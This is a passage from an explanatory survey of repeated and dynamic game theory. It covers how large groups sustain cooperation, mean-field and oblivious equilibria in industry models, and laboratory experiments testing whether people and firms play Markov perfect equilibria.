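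But the theorem limits the average gain across players, so a few may still gain a lot by deviating. In an example from Sugaya and Wolitzky, a seller chooses high or low quality while many buyers decide whether to buy. High quality costs the seller 1, and the seller earns 2 if everyone buys. A buyer gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one. In a single period, the seller would choose low quality, so nobody would buy.

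If everyone can observe the product's quality, repetition solves the problem for any number of buyers. Suppose the seller produces the wrong quality by mistake 10% of the time, and after a bad product, all the buyers leave forever with some probability. If δ is at least 0.59, the seller aims for high quality, and everyone averages 0.875 instead of 0. Only the seller is tempted to deviate, so the group needs information about only one player.

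Under the theorem, players can still use the date or the past to choose among several one-period equilibria, as with the two drivers at the narrow bridge.

### Punishing players one by one

Large groups can still cooperate if they have enough information about individuals. Suppose public audits reveal each player's result with an independent probability *q* per period, so that *C* grows in proportion to *N*. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for this case. As (1 − δ)*N* log *N*/*C* approaches zero, the players can get any payoffs that exceed those of a one-period Nash equilibrium by a fixed margin, provided that small changes to individual payoffs are also feasible. The equilibria are sequentially rational, so they do not rely on threats that players would not carry out.

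For audits, this condition requires (1 − δ) log *N*/*q* to be small. With δ = 0.999 and *q* = 0.1, it is 0.07 for 1,000 players and 0.14 for a million. With a yes-or-no signal, (1 − δ)*N*/*C* rises from 1.4 to more than 1,400 over the same range. The theorem does not specify how small the audit quantity must be, but group size matters far less when audits reveal individual behaviour.

The proof divides the game into long blocks of periods. Each player builds up a score based only on the reports about that player, and the scores determine who is favoured in the next block. Over a long block, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Very rarely, a player's score reaches its limit and can no longer provide incentives, which disrupts play for everyone. The probability that this happens to at least one player is at most *N* times the probability for a single player, which is why the condition includes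 log *N*.

The game above allows such individual punishments even though everyone benefits equally from cooperation. Suppose each player normally cooperates in 80% of periods, for a payoff of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. In a large group, requiring one player to cooperate in every period lowers that player's payoff to about 0.3 and hardly affects the others.

Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors its members' sales, and those who break its rules can face searches, fines and eventually the loss of their farms. The cartel does not rely on the threat of a general price war. But it has government backing, so it is not a pure example of cooperation that players enforce among themselves.

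*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) studies groups in which some players may be committed to never contributing to a public good. In a large population, voluntary provision is then impossible even if the group can pay contributors individually, but it becomes possible if the group can also penalise non-contributors.

### Punishing everyone at once

Trigger strategies usually punish the whole group. This works badly in large groups, even if everyone can see exactly what each player did.

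In the earlier game with mistakes 1% of the time, the players could defect forever once the number of defections in a single period reaches a limit. If the limit is low, mistakes soon end cooperation, but if it is high, one extra defection rarely triggers the punishment. With 1,000 players, the best limit is 21 defections, about twice the expected number. Mistakes alone reach it in 0.15% of periods, and a deliberate defection raises that probability to only 0.32%, so the players have to be extremely patient for the threat to deter them.

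| Number of players | Lowest δ that supports cooperation with the best limit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 |
| 10,000 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻²¹ |

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a general version for equilibria in which all players' future payoffs move together along a single line, as when a price war hurts everyone equally. Substantial cooperation in such an equilibrium requires 1/(1 − δ) to grow almost exponentially with *N*. More precise signals do not remove this requirement, because collective punishment reduces all the information to one decision about whether to punish everyone.

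They see this as a formal version of an argument by David Hume. Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows that failing to do their part would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". He argued that a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others.

### When free riding leaves a trace

In a repeated game, a past defection does not affect later payoffs, so a Markov strategy cannot punish it. Iijima and Oyama (2025), in *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, study a population in which past choices persist. Each of *N* people leaves at a random time, after one unit of time on average, and is replaced by a newcomer who decides permanently on arrival whether to contribute to a public good. At each moment, everyone's payoff is the share of people who contribute, minus *c* for contributors.

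Suppose newcomers can see exactly how many people contribute, and contribute only if everyone else does. If a newcomer joins a population of contributors and also contributes, their average payoff is 1 − *c*. If they free ride instead, every later newcomer will normally free ride too, and the share of contributors will shrink as the existing ones leave. With a discount rate of *r*, free riding then pays

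(1 + *r*)/(2 + *r*) × (*N* − 1)/*N*.

With *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.4, contributing yields 0.6 and free riding yields at most 0.52, regardless of population size. Once someone has free ridden, newcomers have no reason to contribute if *c* is at least 1/*N*. The strategies are therefore an equilibrium for every population of three or more, and a single free rider can trigger the punishment even in a population of a million. The strategies depend only on the current number of contributors, which affects payoffs, so the equilibrium is Markov perfect and nobody has to remember who free rode.

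Noisy observation removes this equilibrium in large populations. Iijima and Oyama assume that when the share of contributors changes slightly, the probabilities of what newcomers see change at most proportionally. Then, in every symmetric equilibrium of a large enough population, each person acts almost as if their choice did not affect anyone else's. Free riding always gives a higher payoff when others' behaviour is fixed, so nobody contributes.

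For example, suppose each newcomer asks ten randomly chosen people and contributes only if all ten do. If one person in a population of a million free rides, a newcomer has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of asking that person. Newcomers who ask a free rider become free riders too, so free riding spreads, but it is very rare at first. A rough calculation suggests that it takes about one and a half average lifetimes to become common. By then, there is a nearly 80% chance that the original free rider has left. The delay grows with the logarithm of the population, so in a large enough population the punishment comes too late to deter anyone.

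Small random shocks to payoffs removed the mixed entry equilibrium discussed earlier. Iijima and Oyama point out that strategies that react abruptly to a change in the population can still survive such shocks when observation is exact and players strictly prefer to follow them.

The result also depends on how the noise compares with the size of the population. For a given amount of noise, the punishment stops working once the population is large enough. But if the population is fixed and the noise becomes small enough, newcomers can again tell when a single person has free ridden, so the punishment works.

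## Can players in a large game respond to averages instead of to each rival?

When observation is noisy, a large group cannot react to a single free rider, so its members may have little reason to track each other individually. Leaving out this tracking would also simplify economists' models, because the number of cases a Markov strategy must cover grows quickly with the number of firms.

### Small players and fixed plans

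Players follow fixed plans in an open-loop equilibrium, but in a closed-loop equilibrium their strategies may react to what they observe, so each player has to consider how the others will respond to a deviation. In *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, first published in 1988, Fudenberg and Levine (2008) ask when these responses are negligible if every player is small, which would make the two kinds of equilibrium nearly the same.

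Even when each player is too small to affect the average, others may still respond to what that player does if everyone can see it. Suppose a large population plays for two periods. In the first period, each person can give up 0.5 units of payoff to contribute to a public good, and gets almost nothing back from their own contribution. In the second period, each person chooses A or B. The payoff from A is twice the share of people who choose A, and the payoff from B is the share who choose B, so everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria of that period.

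If people's plans depend only on the date, nobody contributes. But people who can react to what others did can all choose A if everyone contributed and B otherwise. A free rider then saves 0.5 and loses 1, however large the population is.

According to Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel's *Open and Closed Loop Nash Equilibria in Games with a Continuum* (2013), Fudenberg and Levine's counterexample also has two stages and individually observed actions. It has a continuum of players, and she objects that observing every individual defeats the purpose of such models, which is to describe people too insignificant to notice. If the players in our example saw only the share of contributors, one free rider would not change that share, so the threat would fail.

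Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel proves that open-loop and closed-loop equilibria lead to the same actions in a large class of games with a continuum of players and no randomness. Players in these games affect one another only through aggregates, such as total catch or average price. One player's deviation doesn't change the path of any aggregate, so the other players have nothing to react to. Each player therefore faces a one-person problem without uncertainty, and a plan fixed in advance solves it as well as a rule that responds to the state.

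A finite game with many players can behave differently from a game with a continuum of players. In the fishery with δ = 0.9, open-loop players use only 10% of the stock however large *n* is, while the share that Markov players use approaches 100% as *n* grows. When one player saves a fish, each rival hardly reacts, but together the rivals take almost all of it.

The open-loop result holds in large groups only because running out of fish is infinitely bad. Suppose one of 1,000 players doubled their planned catch in every period and the stock did not grow. The stock would run out in the 66th period. Until then, the player would gain log 2 = 0.69 in each period, or about 6.9 in total after discounting. Periods from the 66th onwards have a combined weight of only about 0.01, so a penalty of 100 per period for running out would total about 1, too little to deter the player.

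### Replying to the long-run average

Plans fixed by date work badly for firms that have their own good and bad luck. In *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008) let each firm respond to its own state and the long-run average state of the industry, but not to the current states of its rivals. They call this an oblivious equilibrium. The closely related stationary equilibrium applies the same idea to a model with infinitely many firms.

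A stationary equilibrium consists of a strategy and a distribution of firms over states, such that:

- the strategy is optimal for a firm that expects the distribution to stay the same forever;
- the distribution stays the same when all firms use the strategy.

For example, suppose each firm has either a good or a poor product. A good product earns 1 − *h* per period, where *h* is the share of rivals with good products. After each period, it becomes poor with probability 1/3. A poor product earns nothing, but its owner can pay 0.9 to have a good one next period. The discount factor is 0.9.

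1. Guess that *h* is always 0.6. A good product then earns 0.4 per period and is worth *V* = 0.4 + 0.9 × (2/3)*V*, so *V* = 1.
2. Upgrading costs 0.9 now and brings a product worth 1 next period, which is worth 0.9 now. Firms with poor products are therefore indifferent, and we can let each upgrade with probability one half.
3. In each period, a third of the good products become poor, which is 20% of all firms. Half of the other 40% upgrade, which is also 20%. The share stays at 0.6, so the guess was correct.

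A computer can find the answer by correcting its guesses. If the guess is 0.5, every firm with a poor product upgrades, and the long-run share is 0.75. If the guess is 0.7, no firm upgrades and the share falls to zero, so the right value is between 0.5 and 0.7.

Computing an oblivious strategy takes no longer when firms are added. If each firm has 40 possible states, the strategy needs only 40 entries, one for each state. Weintraub and colleagues estimate that storing an exact Markov strategy for 20 such firms would take more than 20 million gigabytes.

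### How much does a firm lose by not looking?

With finitely many firms, the actual share of good products fluctuates around 0.6. A firm with a poor product would do better to upgrade when the share is low and wait when it is high. But only about a sixth of any gap from 0.6 remains after one period, so a shortfall of 0.1 makes upgrading worth only about 0.015 more than waiting. The table shows how much a firm gains by checking the actual share before a single decision if its rivals stay oblivious.

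| Number of rivals | Typical gap between the actual share and 60% | Gain from checking once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 percentage points | 0.009 |
| 100 | 5 percentage points | 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 percentage points | 0.001 |

The gain from watching rivals falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, and even with ten rivals it is about 1% of the cost of upgrading. If watching them costs anything, a firm may be better off ignoring them. Weintraub and colleagues therefore suggest that oblivious behaviour may sometimes be a realistic model of firms in its own right.

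Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2011), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, prove a general version. If all of a player's rivals use the stationary equilibrium strategy and their starting states are drawn from the equilibrium distribution, the most the player could gain by switching to any other Markov strategy approaches zero as the number of players grows. They call this the asymptotic Markov equilibrium property.

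The property concerns payoffs and gives no rate of convergence. It does not imply that the strategies are close to those of an exact Markov perfect equilibrium, which may prescribe different actions as long as the payoffs differ little. It also does not imply that every Markov perfect equilibrium has a stationary counterpart. For example, in the population where a single free rider ends all contributions, the equilibrium depends on newcomers seeing the exact current number of contributors, to which oblivious players would not react.

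*Industry Dynamics* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010) shows that, in large markets, the set of oblivious equilibria of a finite model approaches the set of stationary equilibria of the infinite model. The conditions are similar to those under which stationary equilibria are good approximations.

### Dominant firms

These theorems need more than a large number of firms. Suppose 1,000 small firms of size 1 and one giant, whose size switches between 0 and 1,000, share a market in proportion to their size. A small firm's market share is 1/1,000 when the giant is absent and 1/2,000 when it is at full size. Knowing the giant's average size is a poor substitute for knowing its current size, and adding a few more small firms would not help. Weintraub and colleagues give Microsoft's position in software as a real example.

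They rule this out with a "light-tail" condition, which roughly requires that very large firms be too rare to have much effect on the rest. Adlakha and colleagues show which features of an industry guarantee it. In one of their models, a firm can invest to raise its quality *x*, and its revenue is proportional to (*x* + 1)^θ. The result depends on θ:

| Increase in quality | Gain in (*x* + 1)^θ if θ = 1/2 | Gain in (*x* + 1)^θ if θ = 3/2 |
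|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 4 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| From 99 to 100 | 0.05 | 15 |

If θ is below 1, leading firms gain less and less from further investment, so they eventually let their quality slip. A stationary equilibrium then exists, and every such equilibrium has the approximation property. If θ is 1 or more, leaders may keep investing without limit. The industry is then likely to become concentrated, and there may be no stationary equilibrium.

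Growth can also be unlimited when firms learn from better rivals. For this case, Adlakha and colleagues add a condition that limits learning. In effect, a firm that invests nothing must lose quality on average, even when it learns as much as possible from others.

The number of firms needed for a good approximation varies widely. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005), an earlier version of their 2008 paper, computed bounds on the error and found the approximation useful for industries with hundreds of firms, and sometimes with tens. In the 2008 paper, the approximation worked well in one example even though the four largest firms had almost the whole market, but failed in another until there were more than 1,000 firms. Researchers therefore need to check the error in each application.

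When one firm dominates an industry, an obvious approach is for firms to track it individually and treat the others as an average. Weintraub and colleagues considered a broader version, in which firms respond to a few summary statistics of the industry, but could not prove that the resulting behaviour would be close to a Markov perfect equilibrium.

### Common shocks

Averaging works only if good and bad luck affect each firm independently. Suppose a new technology occasionally turns every good product into a poor one at once. The share of good products then drops to zero, however many firms there are. Upgrading is more profitable than usual just afterwards, and firms that know only the long-run average miss the opportunity.

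Weintraub and colleagues and Adlakha and colleagues exclude shocks common to all firms from their main theorems. A model can allow for these shocks by letting firms respond to them as well as to their own state. Weintraub and colleagues extended their approach this way in a companion paper.

### Populations that change over time

A long-run average is also of little use during a transition, such as when people are adopting a new technology. Mean-field games replace the constant average with a forecast of how the whole population will change. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions developed the theory, and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines developed it independently.

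Suppose that in each period players choose the probabilities with which they move between states. Let *m*ₜ(*x*) be the share of the population in state *x* at date *t*, and *v*ₜ(*x*) the value of being there. A mean-field equilibrium satisfies two equations:

*v*ₜ(*x*) = max over *a* of [ *u*(*x*, *m*ₜ, *a*) + the sum over *y* of *a*(*y*)*v*ₜ₊₁(*y*) ],

*m*ₜ₊₁(*y*) = the sum over *x* of *m*ₜ(*x*)*a*ₜ(*x*, *y*).

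Here *a*(*y*) is the chosen probability of moving to state *y*, *u* is the current payoff, and *a*ₜ(*x*, *y*) is the maximizing choice in state *x*. The value equation runs backwards from the last date, because today's choice depends on future values. The population equation runs forwards from the starting distribution. The two equations have to be solved together, because the best choices depend on the forecast and the forecast has to match what people choose.

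With ten states, these equations need only ten values and ten shares for each date, however many players there are.

*Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discrete Finite-Player and Mean-Field Games* (Höfer, Soner and Yılmaz, 2025) gives an example in which people want to be where others are. Half of a population starts in each of two places, and everyone can move once. Each person then loses an amount equal to the share of people in the other place.

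First suppose that moving with probability *a* carries a penalty of *a*². If people expect a share *m* > 1/2 to end up in the first place, those in the second gain 2*m* − 1 by moving, so they move with probability (2*m* − 1)/2. The share in the first place then becomes 1/2 + (2*m* − 1)/4, which is less than *m*, so the expectation is wrong. The only equilibrium is for everyone to stay where they are.

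If moving costs only *a*²/4, there are three equilibria, in which people all end up in the first place, all end up in the second, or stay evenly divided. In the original model, the cost of moving depends on the length of a period. Shorter periods raise the cost of a given probability of moving, which makes the equilibrium unique again in this example.

A mean-field equilibrium starts from one population distribution and does not specify what players would do from another. Höfer and colleagues also define a mean-field Markov perfect equilibrium, which specifies behaviour for every possible distribution. The two differ much as Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium do, although here no single player can push the population off its path. The equation for the stronger concept is called the master equation, and it gives each player's value as a function of their own state and the entire distribution.

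### Do large finite games approach the mean-field game?

If every player in a large finite game uses a mean-field strategy, nobody can gain much by deviating. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019) prove this in *Discrete Mean Field Games* for games with finitely many states and actions, and show that the possible gain approaches zero as the number of players grows.

However, equilibria of finite games do not always approach a mean-field equilibrium as the number of players grows. Doncel and colleagues construct counterexamples based on retaliation, as in tit-for-tat, in which the payoffs do not converge either. In the public-goods game of the previous section, for example, players who see exactly whether anyone defected can each get 0.5 per period in a group of any size. In the mean-field version, nobody can detect a single defection, so everyone defects and gets 0.

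Lacker (2020), in *On the Convergence of Closed-Loop Nash Equilibria to the Mean Field Game*, found conditions under which such equilibria disappear in the limit. Player *i*'s state *X*ᵢ moves in continuous time until a fixed final date:

d*X*ᵢ = *b*(*t*, *X*ᵢ, *m*ⁿ, *a*ᵢ)d*t* + d*W*ᵢ.

The function *b* gives the direction and speed of movement, which depend on the player's action *a*ᵢ and on the current distribution *m*ⁿ of all *n* players' states. The last term is random noise, independent across players. In the mean-field game, a forecast replaces *m*ⁿ and must equal the distribution that optimal behaviour produces.

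Lacker assumes that payoffs and speeds are bounded and continuous, and that the available choices satisfy a convexity condition. As *n* grows, the path of the population distribution in any sequence of closed-loop equilibria, exact or increasingly close to exact, has at least one limit. Every such limit is a mean-field equilibrium in a slightly broad sense, even if players respond to the whole history of everyone's states. Retaliation does not persist here because noise constantly disturbs every player's state, so nobody can be sure that a rival has deviated.

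The proof is difficult mainly because one player's change of strategy can have a large effect if many others react to it. Lacker shows that, on average, only a few players can be this influential at once. The theorem allows a shrinking fraction of players to choose very poor strategies.

It describes the path of the population but gives no rate of convergence. Lacker notes that more precise results exist when the mean-field equilibrium is unique and the master equation has a smooth enough solution. These include explicit error bounds and a central limit theorem for random deviations of the usual order 1/√*n*.

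Open-loop equilibria have the same kind of limits as closed-loop equilibria under somewhat stronger continuity assumptions. This supports Fudenberg and Levine's intuition, but Lacker mentions a model with abrupt interactions in which the two kinds of limits differ.

### Which limit, if there are several?

Lacker also proves that, under some technical conditions, the limit is unique if players' choices affect others only through payoffs and, roughly, players prefer less crowded states. When players want to be together, there may be several mean-field equilibria, and the finite games may converge to only some of them.

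*On the convergence problem in Mean Field Games* (2018) studies a two-state game of this kind. Lacker reports that the game has up to three mean-field equilibria, only one of which is the limit of the *n*-player equilibria as *n* grows. In another model he describes, the finite games converge to a random mixture of two equilibria and never to the third. The population's path can therefore be unpredictable even when random shocks to individual players average out.

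The equilibria that are not selected may still be approximate equilibria of large finite games. Lacker proves that, under an additional continuity condition, every mean-field equilibrium with a predictable path is the limit of approximate equilibria with *n* players. Players can therefore have almost nothing to gain by deviating from a strategy that is still far from any exact equilibrium.

*Closed-loop convergence for mean field games with common noise* (2021) extends the convergence theorem to games with common shocks, where players respond to a random population distribution. The paper also proves that every mean-field equilibrium in the broad sense is a limit of approximate equilibria with *n* players, if the players can condition their actions on a shared random signal.

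Höfer and colleagues prove a stronger kind of convergence for Markov perfect equilibria in discrete time. As *n* grows, the values and strategies of the *n*-player equilibrium approach those of the mean-field Markov perfect equilibrium, uniformly over all states and population distributions. They assume that costs change smoothly with the population and that the cost of moving rises steeply enough. The time steps and the horizon must also be short, though the same bounds on their length work for any number of players. Over longer horizons, the *n*-player game still has a unique symmetric equilibrium if the time steps are short enough, but the step length their proof allows shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

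## Do people and firms behave as Markov perfect equilibrium predicts?

Markov strategies are easier to test for in a laboratory than with field data, because experimenters set the payoffs and so know exactly what belongs in the state. They can check whether people in the same state behave differently after different histories.

### A dilemma with two states

In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma with a low state and a high state. The table gives one player's payoffs in US cents.

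| | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the low state | 100 | 30 | 125 | 60 |
| Payoff in the high state | 200 | 130 | 280 | 190 |
| Next state, from low | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Next state, from high | High | High | High | Low |

Play began in the low state and continued after each period with probability 0.75, which acts as the discount factor. Each student played 15 games with randomly chosen partners.

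In the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium without randomising, both players cooperate in the low state and defect in the high one. Play alternates between the two states, and each player averages about 139 cents. Players defect in the high state because a player who defects alone there gets 280 instead of 200 and the state stays high, so a partner using a Markov strategy would not react. With trigger strategies, the players cooperate in both states and switch to the Markov equilibrium after any defection. These strategies are subgame perfect, and each player averages 175.

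To find out which strategies the students used, Vespa and Wilson listed ten and worked out the choices each would have led to against the same partner. They then estimated the mix of strategies that made the observed choices most likely, allowing for random mistakes. Slightly more than a fifth of play fitted the Markov perfect strategy, about 30% fitted trigger strategies and about a quarter fitted tit-for-tat.

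These shares depend on which rules are listed, because a student who follows an unlisted rule is counted under the closest listed one. Short games also make some rules hard to tell apart. For example, someone who would punish a defection but never faces one behaves just like someone who always cooperates.

Vespa and Wilson then changed one feature of the game at a time. When they cut the reward for defecting alone in the high state from 280 to 250, the Markov perfect equilibrium stayed the same, but its estimated share was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The equilibrium became more common when a player's choice affected the other player only through the next state. They also proposed an index that predicts how common Markov play will be. It fits all their treatments, but they developed it from these results, so it still needs a test on new games.

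### Changing how the state moves

In *Experimenting with the Transition Rule in Dynamic Games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2018), 252 students played a similar game under three rules for setting the state. Under the first, the players' choices determined the next state, as before. Under the second, a random draw determined it each period. Under the third, the state stayed fixed for the whole game. The continuation probability was again 0.75.

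The payoffs in the low state were the same as before. In the high state, each player got 180 if both cooperated and 150 if both defected. A player who defected alone got 250 in an easy version and 300 in a hard one. Under all three rules and in both versions, the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium without randomising is to defect in both states.

Subgame-perfect equilibrium allows for more variation. If the state is always high, defecting once gains 70 in the easy version and 120 in the hard one, but loses 30 in every later period, a discounted total of 30 × 0.75/0.25 = 90. Trigger strategies can therefore support cooperation only in the easy version. If choices determine the state, a defection also leads back to the low state, where mutual defection yields only 60. That extra loss is enough to support cooperation in both versions.

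| How the state changes | Cooperation, easy version | Cooperation, hard version |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 60% | 35% |
| By a random draw | 56% | 38% |
| Through the players' choices | 63% | 61% |

The rates come from the last five games of each session. Cooperation fell sharply only where the hard version made cooperation impossible to sustain in the high state.

A more direct test compares how students responded to their partner's last move. It covers students who were now in the high state, had cooperated twice, and had a partner who cooperated in the first period. In the easy version where choices determined the state, 96% of these students cooperated again if the partner had just cooperated, but only 24% did if the partner had just defected. The state was high in both cases, so a Markov player would have done the same in both.

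On average across the six treatments, the Markov perfect strategy matched 48% of choices, slightly fewer than the 50% expected from random guessing. The trigger strategy that supports the most cooperative equilibrium matched 81%.

One result fits neither equilibrium concept. When the state stayed low for a whole game, the easy and hard versions were identical. Yet both players cooperated in the first period of 55% of these games in the easy version and only 32% in the hard one. There was no difference at the start of the sessions, but one grew as students gained experience. Students who had struggled to cooperate in the hard high-state game apparently became less trusting of new partners in the low-state game too, which an equilibrium of a single game cannot explain.

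### Where Markov strategies do better

Markov strategies fit behaviour better in some games about shared resources. *An Experimental Investigation of Cooperation in the Dynamic Common Pool Game* (Vespa, 2020) studies a game in which players share a resource that grows if they leave it alone. An early version of the experiment had two players and at most three choices per period. Trigger strategies could support the efficient outcome, but no Markov equilibrium could.

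Vespa compared the players' choices with those prescribed by different strategies. The most common behaviour fitted an equilibrium Markov strategy, even when cooperation offered large gains. Markov strategies became less popular as those gains increased, although the past was no more relevant to payoffs.

*The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) compared two versions of an experiment, and the two kinds of strategy give opposite predictions about how the results should differ. Participants in both versions built up a public good that lasted from one period to the next, but only in one version could they later withdraw contributions.

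In a Markov equilibrium, people invest less when the stock is higher, so a contribution today partly replaces other people's later contributions. Ruling out withdrawals limits this effect, so the stock is larger in a Markov equilibrium when withdrawals are impossible. If strategies can depend on history, players can use rewards and punishments to sustain efficient investment when withdrawals are possible. The most efficient subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore has a larger stock when withdrawals are possible.

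In an experiment by Battaglini and colleagues, participants accumulated more when contributions were permanent, as the Markov equilibrium predicts. But they accumulated larger stocks than that equilibrium predicts, and there was some evidence that they responded to the history of play. These results are evidence against the most efficient history-dependent equilibrium, but less cooperative ones might also fit the data.

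Svetlana Pevnitskaya and Dmitry Ryvkin reported a similar departure in 2013, in an experiment where production created a harmful stock. On average, participants accumulated less of it than in the Markov perfect equilibrium but more than the efficient amount. In one setting, they produced less when the instructions called the stock "pollution", although the payoffs were the same.

Vespa and Wilson observe that Markov equilibria have predicted behavior well in experiments with many states, while history-dependent play is common in games with one or two. Players may find it harder to agree on a cooperative plan when they have to specify it for many states. However, these experiments also differ in their payoffs and choices. When Vespa and Wilson enlarged the state space of their dilemma by adding small payoff shocks, most play still depended on history, so the number of states cannot be the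 whole explanation.

### Why larger groups cooperate less

A repeated prisoner's dilemma has one state, so Markov perfect equilibrium predicts defection in groups of any size. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martinez-Martinez and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment with groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players could change their action at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. In each session, 24 people played 21 games in groups of changing size and membership.

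In one version, a player gets 14 if everyone cooperates and 10 if everyone defects. A lone defector gets 18 and a lone cooperator gets 6. In between, payoffs depend on the share of the other players who cooperate. The gain from defecting when everyone else cooperates is therefore the same whatever the group's size, and so is the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can be an equilibrium.

Cooperation still fell as groups grew. Martinez-Martinez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, meaning players' doubt about which strategies the others will choose.

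For example, suppose the rounds are separate, the discount factor is 0.9, and each of the *N* − 1 other players uses a trigger strategy with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. A player who uses the trigger strategy earns 4 less in the first round than by defecting, but 4 more in every later round if all the others use it too. Those later gains are worth 36 after discounting, so cooperation is worth trying if *p* to the power *N* − 1 is at least 1/9.

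| Group size | Lowest *p* at which cooperation is worth trying |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 4 | 48% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 9 | 76% |

A player can try cooperating with a single partner even while expecting that partner to defect, but in a group of nine needs to be fairly confident that each of the other eight will cooperate.

Group size had a weaker effect with payoffs that led to less cooperation overall. Cooperation also dropped sharply when players could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. These intermediate choices seem to have led to more conflict, though they could have let people build trust gradually.

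Martinez-Martinez and Normann describe a related experiment by Boczoń and co-authors, who compared groups of two, four and ten players. In their game, a player benefits from the others' cooperation only if all the others cooperate. They also studied how communication affects strategic uncertainty.

In repeated public-goods games, usually with a known end, larger groups sometimes cooperate more. An experiment with 1,110 people in groups of 10, 40 and 100 found that group size had a positive effect on cooperation. In another, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four when each contribution brought a low return to every member, and less when the return was high. If each member's return stays fixed, a contribution creates more total benefit in a larger group, so these experiments change the gains from cooperation along with the number of players.

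Groups of nine or ten are also too small to test the theory that noisy signals make punishment fail in very large groups.

### Estimating costs from firms' behaviour

Economists who study real industries usually cannot observe what it costs a firm to enter a market or how much a new rival would reduce its profits. They estimate these amounts from what firms do, usually by assuming that the firms play a Markov perfect equilibrium, and then use the estimates to forecast the effects of a new policy.

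*Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition* (Salz and Vespa, 2020) tests this method on laboratory data for which the right answers are known. Two firms, each run by a student, are in or out of a market. When both are in, each chooses low or high output. A firm earns *A* from low output and 2*A* from high output, and whichever it chooses, it loses *B* if its rival chooses high. A firm alone in the market earns 2*A*. The discount factor is 0.8.

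At the end of each period, a firm in the market can leave in return for a random payment between 0 and 1. A firm outside can enter by paying a fixed cost *C* plus a random amount between 0 and 1. Each firm sees only its own random amount. Salz and Vespa set *B* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.15, and used values of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.40 for *A*.

An economist who sees only entry and exit can estimate *A*, *B* and *C* in two steps:

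1. **Measure the strategies.** For each state, count how often a firm is in the market in the next period. If a firm stays 46% of the time, it must be accepting any exit payment above 0.46.
2. **Find the payoffs that explain them.** For trial values of *A*, *B* and *C*, calculate what a firm can expect from being in or out, given the measured strategies. Keep the values for which the best choices come closest to the measured ones.

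The Markov assumption lets the economist pool observations from different dates and markets whenever the state is the same. The method also avoids solving for an equilibrium at every trial value of the parameters. If the game has several equilibria, the economist can infer from the data which one the firms are playing, as long as they play the same one throughout the sample. This does not help with forecasting the effects of a policy change, because firms may then switch to another equilibrium.

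### What if the firms collude?

In a Markov perfect equilibrium, both firms choose high output whenever they meet in the market. But if *A* is 0.05 or 0.25, trigger strategies can support low output, which pays both firms more. The economist who assumes Markov play then misreads the data. With *A* = 0.05, theory gives these probabilities that a firm stays in the market:

| | Rival out | Rival in |
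|---|---|---|
| Firms compete | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Firms collude | 0.52 | 0.51 |

A rival's presence lowers a firm's profit by 0.6 if the two compete but by only 0.05 if they collude, so colluding firms hardly react to a rival. An economist who mistakenly assumes that they compete would estimate the loss from competition to be far below 0.6.

To measure the effect, Salz and Vespa ran each version of the game again without an output choice, which made collusion impossible. In the games with an output choice, up to about half of the students tried to collude in the first period. Both members of a pair tried in at most slightly more than a quarter of cases. Collusion usually broke down quickly, and successful collusion made up only about 12% of all output choices. After a breakdown, students mostly chose high output, as in the Markov equilibrium.

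Salz and Vespa then used the estimates from one value of *A* to forecast behaviour at another and compared the forecasts with what students did. The table shows the average error in the predicted value of a firm.

| Estimated at | Forecast for | Error if firms could collude | Error if they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 0.40 | *A* = 0.25 | 38% | 41% |
| *A* = 0.40 | *A* = 0.05 | 69% | 65% |
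| *A* = 0.25 | *A* = 0.40 | 82% | 84% |
| *A* = 0.25 | *A* = 0.05 | 65% | 51% |

The forecast errors were large, but they were mostly about as large when firms could not collude. Forecasts based on *A* = 0.05 were off by several hundred per cent, and by more when firms could collude. In those cases the estimates implied a market so profitable that no firm would ever leave it. When Salz and Vespa isolated the error in *B*, the collusion that occurred caused at most a third of the forecast error that full collusion could have caused.

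A bigger problem was what they call inertia. Students stayed in the market too often and entered it too rarely. The method attributes this behavior to a high cost of entry, so the estimates of *C* averaged 3.4 times the true value. Adding a perceived cost of switching to the model brought the estimates much closer to the true value. In the published version of the study, Salz and Vespa stress that inertia can lead to large prediction errors.

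The students could not talk to each other, whereas members of successful cartels usually communicate or pay each other. The small effect of collusion is therefore better evidence about industries without secret agreements than about those with organised cartels.

### Can field data reveal the difference?

Maskin and Tirole's test is whether past behaviour helps predict current behaviour in a given state. Salz and Vespa point out that it can miss successful collusion. If colluding firms never deviate, they never punish each other, and their entry and exit depend only on the state, so the data look as if they came from a Markov equilibrium. With enough data, the test can detect collusion that breaks down, because firms behave differently in the same state before and after the breakdown.

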